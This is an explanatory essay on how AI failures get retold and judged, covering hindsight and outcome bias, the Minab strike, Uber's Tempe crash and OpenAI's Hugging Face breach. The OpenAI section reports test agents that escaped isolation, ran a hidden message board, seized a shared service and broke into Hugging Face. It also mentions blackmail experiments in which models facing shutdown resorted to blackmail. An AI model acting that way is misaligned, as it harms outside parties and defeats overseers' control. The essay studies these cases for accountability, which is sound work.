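| A test becomes a deployment | Blackmail experiments | Whether the company, the users and the stakes were real |
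| Human help disappears | TaskRabbit | Who supplied the accounts, money, tools and hints |
| A rate becomes "the AI did" | Blackmail experiments | The number of runs and models, and the conditions |

Later accounts can also present a deliberate fault as an accident. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier badly on purpose, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to know whether people would spot the flaw when a tool showed them what the classifier relied on. Gwern found a 2017 article that presented the classifier as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing.

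### Minab: press reports before official findings

A story is much harder to trace when its first record is secret. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

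People soon suspected AI. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes. The software combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

The public has learned what officials know mainly through anonymous sources, whose accounts have shifted. On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed human analysts for overlooking changes in satellite images and public information about the school.

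In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were in the military's targeting platform. If this is right, at least one piece of software gave a correct warning and people ignored it.

Bloomberg published a more detailed account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said that military records still labeled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg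 did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Two articles retold Bloomberg's investigation less carefully. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, listed outdated intelligence and staff cuts in the text but only AI in the headline. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, kept the word "contributed". Because both articles rely on Bloomberg, a reader who finds the claim in all three places has found only one source for it.

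Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's agree that outdated information put the school at risk, but they disagree about the software's role. Albergotti wrote in March that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". That was premature, because people involved in the review later said Maven had contributed to the failure. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence and deserve more weight, but they may have been selective about what they shared, and nobody outside the review can check their account against it.

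The companies have said little. Outlook India reported in September 2026, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer because of its new focus on civilian protection, which TIME described in November in *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

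The review was still unpublished on November 26, after the midterm elections, Newsweek reported. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the elections to release it.

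The public therefore has no official account of what Maven recommended, what data it used, who checked the recommendation, or whether Claude processed any information about the site. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades, in which case planners might have chosen it anyway. The available evidence supports a lesson about outdated records and weak checks much better than one about how much AI added to the danger.

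### What reporters add

Without journalists, the public would know very little about Minab. The government had published no findings after more than 120 days, but Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews with civilians and researchers. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* used satellite images to identify at least seven explosions, and reported that at least one American Tomahawk missile had struck the cluster of buildings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. Other people can check the images and the school's website without trusting an anonymous official.

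Reporters have also exposed failures that companies had not disclosed. In 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters revealed that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants, which had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, a detail that people can easily leave out when they retell the story.

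In 2020 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to an image of a shoplifter. Reporters who interview witnesses or obtain documents, as Dastin and Hill did, create a first record, while an article that summarizes another outlet's investigation is a retelling, even if its headline is equally confident.

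### Can a false story carry a true lesson?

After telling the tank story, Fraser (1998) conceded that it might be apocryphal but said "it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem with neural networks perfectly. Hamilton defended the drone story similarly, saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

Neural networks do learn accidental features of their training data. *When data is messy* (Willison, 2020) describes a network that learned to recognize tench, a kind of fish, partly by the fingers holding them, because most of its tench photographs showed anglers with their catch. The drone story can also be read as an argument. If training rewards a system only for destroying targets, and an operator sometimes forbids it to, removing the operator would increase its reward. Anyone can assess that argument by asking whether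 developers train real systems this way and whether such a system could find and carry out the plan.

But an invented story is not evidence of how common or severe a problem is, and listeners are likely to form an impression of both. Gwern objects to the tank legend for this reason and recommends using real examples. In one, from a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a program that recognized cars scored 57% on the image collection it had learned from and 36% on another. That is a serious loss, but in most versions of the legend the network does no better than chance. An engineer guided by the legend might watch for total collapse and miss a smaller decline.

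Presenting a hypothetical as an event also makes the lesson easier to dismiss. Someone who learns that the drone test never happened may reject the argument about rewards too, even though the argument never depended on the test.

Anthropic's blackmail experiments revealed something a thought experiment could not. In a thought experiment about an AI facing shutdown, the author decides what the AI does. When Anthropic tested real models in its scenario, the rate of blackmail ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the model.

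## Judging decisions by what was known at the time

Readers who have traced a failure back to its first record still know how it ended, which the people involved did not know at the time. People often conclude from public failures that somebody should have seen the trouble coming, and knowing the ending can distort that judgment in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Suppose that on the evening before the freight company lost its database, the founder would have put the chance of such a loss at 1%. If the founder now feels that the chance was obviously 30%, that is hindsight bias. A founder who still says 1% would show outcome bias by calling the employee who set up the agent reckless while admiring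 a rival firm that took the same risk and lost nothing.

Hindsight bias is a mistake about the odds, but outcome bias can affect even someone who judges the odds correctly. Reading an email from the evening before might correct the founder's memory of the odds, but the founder might still blame the employee for bad luck.

### What the experiments found

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints them. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false.

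In one run of the Gurkha experiment, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average. Students who read that the British had won gave them 57%. A false report that the Gurkhas had won also raised their estimated chance of victory, from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, those who had read an outcome thought it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

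The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a detail in an incident report may look like a warning sign only to someone who already knows what happened.

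In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not. They still overestimated what they would have known. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated that experiment and found the same bias in 890 people. The same researchers also repeated a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff. In that study, people who learned the first result of a scientific study were more confident that further trials would produce it again than people who only imagined that result. In the same way, a single publicized failure might lead people to overestimate the chance of a recurrence.

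Other attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have failed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists unsuccessful ones from 2024 and 2025 beside the success of 2021. The wider literature still supports a real but modest effect. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the estimates of people who knew an outcome and those of people who did not. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome will rate it as more predictable than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. So hindsight bias justifies checking a critic's claim, but not assuming that the critic is wrong.

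Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a surgeon offers a man with heart disease an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8% of patients. The surgeon operates, and the man recovers in some versions and dies in others. Students rated the decision as worse when he died, although they knew the 8% figure and understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. When asked, they generally agreed that the result should not count.

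Experts also let outcomes affect how they judge decisions. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to review the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version. Making the injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28.

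Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) studied the question closest to the one people ask after an AI incident. Participants acting as city officials decided in advance whether to pay for a precaution at a drawbridge to reduce the risk of a flood, and 76% concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Others acted as jurors after a flood. They had the same background evidence, and 57% found the city negligent for not having paid for the precaution.

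### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski told a third group of participants that the flood had happened and instructed them to guard against hindsight, but 56% still found the city negligent.

Asking people to argue for other outcomes works better. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history with three possible diagnoses. Among those who learned the "correct" diagnosis, fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason each of the three might be right. But asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten struggled, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable, and showed more bias.

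The most reliable remedy is to hide the outcome from the people judging the decision. A company could take the alert that preceded an incident, remove anything that identifies it, mix it with 30 other alerts from the same month, and ask engineers elsewhere which tests they would have stopped. If they pick out the alert that preceded the incident, the people on duty had little excuse for not acting on it. This is hard to do with a famous case, because most qualified reviewers will recognize it.

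### Reconstructing the view from inside

Reviewers who know the outcome can still try to work out how things looked to people who did not. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker set out a method for this in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. Dekker assumes people do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they want, what they know and what they are paying attention to. If an action looks baffling, the investigator has probably not yet found out what the person was facing.

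The investigator first lays out the events in order, in the language of the people who did the work, and divides them into episodes. For each episode, the investigator establishes which readings, messages and alarms people had in front of them, how these were changing, and what else they had to attend to. The next step is to work out what each person knew and was trying to achieve. General explanations, such as time pressure or poor communication, come last, because an investigator who starts with one tends to find facts that fit it.

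Dekker warns against gathering clues that were spread over days and several departments and presenting them together, which makes them look impossible to miss. The people involved never saw them together. A fact may have been available in a log without being observable to someone doing a particular job at a particular hour. Dekker is also wary of saying what people "could have" or "should have" done, because this describes events that did not happen instead of explaining what did.

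Reconstructing what someone saw and wanted explains a decision without approving of it. Even a reckless person usually has reasons, so an investigator who stops at the reconstruction can make any decision look reasonable. Reviewers can then ask whether a competent colleague with the same information would have acted differently, a comparison that does not depend on how things turned out.

### The warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

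OpenAI's critics say it ignored warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. Missing a warning means never seeing it, which is a different fault from seeing it and failing to act. "Ignored" is a stronger charge than either, since it suggests that somebody saw the warning and did not bother with it.

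The table lists the main events according to OpenAI, with a column for what staff did not yet know. All the tests ran in an environment that was supposed to isolate agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What they had yet to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no decision to stop | Agents had been leaving one another messages for two weeks |
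| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the day before |
| July 5 | After the service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials and closed the known routes. Tests resumed on July 7 | The leaders in charge did not grasp the importance of the message board. Agents would be back on the internet by July 8 |
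| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and widened its investigation | Agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before |

Staff investigated the alert on both June 27 and July 5, and in July they repaired what they found, so "ignored" is a poor description. Their decisions may still have been bad, but if so, the fault was in how they interpreted the evidence.

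In another episode, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a story from The New York Times. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to messages the newspaper saw. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously but needs to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

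Those emails are valuable evidence because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. They also described a real gap, as OpenAI later acknowledged that its tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning had not been running on the tests behind the break-in. But the emails do not show that anyone expected agents to attack another company, and outsiders don't know how many other worried emails the same executives received about dangers that never materialized.

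Some accounts of the June alert already show hindsight. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list it as an alert that staff had "overridden", and add in the same entry that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on the board. Forlini attributes those figures to METR and Redwood Research, whose review covered only the week of July 7 to 13. If the figures describe that week, nobody on call on June 27 could have seen them, and including them in an account of the alert makes the decision to continue look much worse than it was.

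The word "knew" causes a similar problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* said OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. One team knew this, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what the agents' messages meant, even though responders had described the message board eight days earlier. In Dekker's terms, the information was available inside the company but not observable to the people who decided to restart the tests.

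This partly excuses those leaders, but not OpenAI. Companies decide in advance who must hear about an alert and who may stop a test. A reviewer can judge those arrangements by what the company knew when it made them. A developer that gives hacking tests to its most capable models can foresee that some alerts will matter to more than one team. The strongest criticism may therefore apply more to the people who designed the system for passing on warnings than to the engineer on call.

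Outsiders can reconstruct the decision only in part. Dekker's method requires the employees' reasoning, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains none. The June test measured whether models could find and exploit security flaws, so the on-call staff may have taken a network scan as a sign that the test was working normally. They may also have been handling five other alerts, or have assumed that another team was dealing with the message board. OpenAI has the chat logs and could interview the staff, but it has not published their account of the decision.

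### How many alerts come to nothing

Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, the same signal arrives among many others, most of which turn out not to matter. To judge whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out not to matter, what each alert showed at the time, and what would have been lost by stopping.

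An invented example shows why the number of harmless alerts matters so much. Suppose a developer's monitoring tools raise 2,000 alerts about its agents in a year. The developer also has ten serious incidents, nine of which each followed a single alert. An investigator who starts from the incidents will find that 90% of them came with a warning, which makes the developer look careless. An engineer who starts from the alerts will find that those same nine make up only about one in every 222.

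Now suppose 40 of the alerts were more serious than the rest, because staff confirmed that an agent had got out of its test environment.

| Kind of alert | Number in the year | Followed by a serious incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that an agent had got out | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All others | 1,960 | 3 | 0.15% |
| Total | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% |

Whether to stop also depends on the costs. Suppose stopping a test costs $500,000, a serious incident costs $50 million, and stopping always prevents the incident. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above 1%. Stopping for every alert would cost $1 billion and avoid $450 million of damage, while stopping only for the 40 confirmed cases would cost $20 million and avoid $300 million. An engineer who let a test continue after an ordinary alert therefore made a sensible choice, even if that alert was one of the three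 followed by an incident. Continuing after a confirmed escape was a bad risk, even though nothing would have happened 85% of the time.

OpenAI's report doesn't include a count of comparable alerts, so outsiders can't fill in this table for the real case. But the company says it works constantly to prevent reward hacking, in which models find unintended ways to score well. Its staff therefore probably see a lot of odd but harmless behavior, and one more agent breaking a rule may not have seemed remarkable.

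But the events staff saw in late May and June resembled the 40 serious alerts much more than the other 1,960. In May a team saw agents reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. In June responders learned that agents were using a shared service to communicate and to reach other systems. Staff could see that the isolation had failed without knowing about Hugging Face. By July 5, they also knew that the agents could find a security flaw unknown to the software's maker, so they had reason to expect that the agents might find another after the repairs.

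OpenAI also seems to have been able to tolerate a short stop. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7 after repairing the service, so it had already accepted a delay of about two days. Emails reported by The New York Times suggest that executives worried about release dates, which a longer halt might have threatened. For comparison, OpenAI said after the break-in that it had paused some training of its latest models and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, with significant cost and delay.

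The July repairs also show that stopping is not enough by itself. Agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart, through flaws that the repairs had not fixed. If the on-call staff had halted the June test for two days, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted it, the break-in might still have happened. The Next Web claimed in its headline that earlier signals "could have prevented" it. OpenAI had written only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and whether that response would have worked depends on what staff would have done with the extra time.

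On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests before it had linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, so its staff were able to act on incomplete evidence. They had more reason to worry by then, because agents had just gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier. We can't tell whether they would have stopped the tests on the evidence available in June.

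### When "hindsight" becomes an excuse

A bad outcome is still some evidence that the risk was high. People who have learned about these biases may overcorrect by dismissing every criticism made after an accident or treating the accident itself as irrelevant.

Fischhoff used the Gurkhas to illustrate how an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. Suppose a historian has studied four almost identical wars, of which the Gurkhas won two, and then learns that they won a fifth. The historian should now think such victories somewhat more likely. Similarly, suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer's tests carried a 1% or a 20% chance of a break-in. A break-in is 20 times as likely under the higher risk, so if one happens, the outsider should be about 95% confident that the risk was 20%.

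This reasoning is sound because the outsider did not know the risk. Baron and Hershey's students did know it, so they could learn nothing new about the surgeon's decision from the patient's death. Public AI failures are usually more like the outsider's case, because companies reveal little about their tests beforehand. But the calculation shows only that the risk was probably high. Determining whether the staff could have known that requires records from the time.

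The L'Aquila trial shows how both errors can arise in one case. In 2009 a group of scientists and an official met to assess tremors near the Italian city. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people, and in 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) uses the verdict as an example of hindsight bias, since nobody can predict earthquakes reliably. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld the official's conviction, with a shorter sentence. He had told the public that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, which seismologists already knew to be wrong. Because his mistake could be recognized before the earthquake, hindsight bias doesn't excuse it.

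OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, stated that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals *could* have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used the same phrase but stated that they *should* have. The post also acknowledged that weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the incident.

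"Could" means only that another response was possible, while "should" implies a fault. The phrase about hindsight weakens that admission. If staff should have acted on what they knew in June, hindsight is unnecessary to reach that judgment, but if the signals' significance is clear only in hindsight, it is hard to see why staff should have acted. OpenAI has not explained which it means.

The admission still deserves considerable weight. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week, and a company facing an investigation has good reason not to volunteer a fault. OpenAI also had access to records that its critics lack. But its managers knew the outcome when they wrote the post, so they are as open to hindsight bias as anyone else. And a company may be more comfortable admitting to weak procedures for passing on alerts than discussing whether executives put release dates ahead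 of monitoring.

OpenAI also said that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim calls for caution because, during the investigation, the company had improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behavior involved in the break-in. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this case partly reflects what OpenAI learned afterward. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitors, and would also count false alarms.

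The company now requires people who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the June arrangements, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless tests, but it also gives reviewers a standard that existed before the event, so they can judge whether staff followed it without knowing how the test ended.

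## How accident investigators establish causes

Finding out what caused a failure is different from judging the people involved, because how sensible a decision was doesn't determine whether it helped cause an accident. Transport investigators have spent decades working out how to establish causes, and their experience is useful to anyone who reads that "the AI" caused a failure.

### Choosing one cause from many

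Suppose the freight company's agent deleted the live database because it confused two similar names. It could do this only because it had permission to delete live data and the company let it act without approval. If any one of these three conditions had been absent, the database would have survived. Each is a cause in that sense, but the columnist named only the agent.

Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for this practice of singling out one condition as the cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that people tend to pick whatever departs from the normal. A house fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people don't blame the oxygen. They do blame it when it leaks into a factory process that is supposed to exclude it and a fire follows, even though the chemistry is the same.

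People also tend to pick as the cause a condition they could change. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver blames cornering too fast, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the car's design. All three can be right, as long as none claims that the other conditions made no difference.

A statement about "the cause" therefore usually combines a factual claim with a choice of emphasis. Investigators can use evidence to rule out a condition that made no difference to the outcome, but not to decide which of several necessary conditions to emphasize.

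### How people divide causality between humans and AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people make this choice when an AI system is involved. In five online experiments, British and American participants read a story in which somebody hacks bank accounts and the owners lose money, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss.

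| Version of the story | Human's average rating | AI's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells the human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

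Participants gave more weight to whoever chose the illegal method, but they also rated humans higher than AI systems in the same role. A human who ordered the hacking scored 82, while an AI that gave the same order scored 56.

Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. In the version where the human ordered the hacking, these estimates were about the same for the human and the AI, but participants still rated the human as more of a cause.

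Ratings also depended on how many parties the story mentioned. One version of the second story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In that version, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged.

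These ratings came from people who judged one fictional crime and knew exactly what each party had done, which readers of AI news rarely know. The ratings aren't evidence of what causes real incidents, but they suggest that a reporter can change whom readers hold responsible just by mentioning or omitting the developer.

### How a formal investigation works

Formal investigators also have to choose what to emphasize, but their procedures require them to collect and check the facts first. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association IATA, describes the international procedure for aviation investigations.

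The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The authority takes custody of the wreckage and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, each of which may send a representative. If the accident has drawn wide public attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days.

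The final report has separate parts for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Before publishing it, the lead country sends a draft to the other participating countries, which have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. If the lead country rejects their comments, it should append them to the report. It should publish the report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

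The company that made a machine usually knows the most about it and has the most to lose from an investigation. The NTSB, the US transport investigator, faces this problem, and AI investigators would too. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the board invites such companies to join an investigation as "parties". They may send technical experts but not lawyers. The parties help gather facts and check the factual reports, but take no part in the analysis. They can propose their own version of the cause, which the board publishes.

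The board can enforce these terms by compelling sworn testimony or expelling a party from the investigation. It removed Tesla from one investigation after the company publicly blamed a dead driver, even though it had been warned not to discuss the cause (Meyer, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona …*).

The NTSB ends an investigation by naming a "probable cause" and listing contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the event would have been less likely or less severe. For European rail accidents, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020) instead treats causal, systemic and contributing factors as "equally important", so a condition that ranks below the cause under NTSB practice could rank equally with it under the European rules.

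The no-blame principle of Annex 13 requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate from the investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015). US law also bars people who sue for damages from using an NTSB report as evidence. Witnesses and companies therefore have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators, though a criminal case may still follow.

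### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Within three months the public had heard three explanations. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was likely not at fault. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) quoted her explanation that Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Moir had relied on video from the car, and told another newspaper that the crash was "unavoidable".

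In May the technology publication The Information cited anonymous sources who blamed the software. Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018) repeated their account that the car had detected Herzberg but classified her as a "false positive". The Outline thought this weakened the earlier story that blamed the operator.

The operator became the focus again in June, when Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and sought a manslaughter charge. According to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, phone records showed that the operator's phone had been streaming a television program. The operator had told police that the phone was not in use.

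The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) appeared 20 months after the crash. Investigators had reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
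| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
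| 1.2 | Finds that it can no longer steer around her, and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The system reported no faults during the trip. It predicted where an object would go partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the pause before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could merely make the impact less severe.

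The investigators then asked what an attentive driver could have done. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Herzberg is visible on the car's video for only the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much brighter than the video suggests. In a test by Tempe police, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian, so an ordinary driver might have needed to be closer to see Herzberg.

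Uber had also disabled another safeguard, Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, tested the same model on a track, the car either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

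The NTSB also listed what it had ruled out, including fatigue, mechanical faults and impairment of the operator by alcohol or drugs. The evidence against impairment was thin, because nobody tested the operator's blood and the board relied on a police specialist who had seen no grounds for a test. Readers can see this weakness because the board explained in its report why it ruled out impairment.

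The board decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works, as contributing factors. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

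### What the early explanations missed

The police chief's explanation suggested there was little to learn about automated driving, because a human driver would have hit Herzberg too. The visibility tests and the timeline contradict this. The first reports also contained some basic factual errors. Jenkins repeated that the car was doing 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, but the NTSB found that the limit was 45.

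The anonymous sources were closer to the truth. Uber had designed the system to pause when it might be reacting to a false alarm. But the system tracked Herzberg until the impact, and most of the lost time came from its failure to predict her path. A rough calculation suggests that removing the pause alone would have helped little. Even if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Engineers who fixed only the response to false alarms would have left the car still discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

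The evidence for blaming the operator is stronger. The operator spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. But someone who blamed only the operator would probably recommend stricter discipline, which Uber had already tried. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had also cut each crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors seldom checked the video recordings of operators.

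The NTSB argued mainly that developers should expect experimental software to fail and have other safeguards for when it does. This lesson doesn't depend on the details of Uber's software, so it applies to more of today's AI systems than the lesson about false alarms.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but none of its six recommendations concerned that operator, so a reader who stopped at the probable cause would miss the changes the board sought. It addressed two recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety federally, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. The board can't force anyone to comply, but recipients usually have to answer, as NHTSA did in a letter in March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020).

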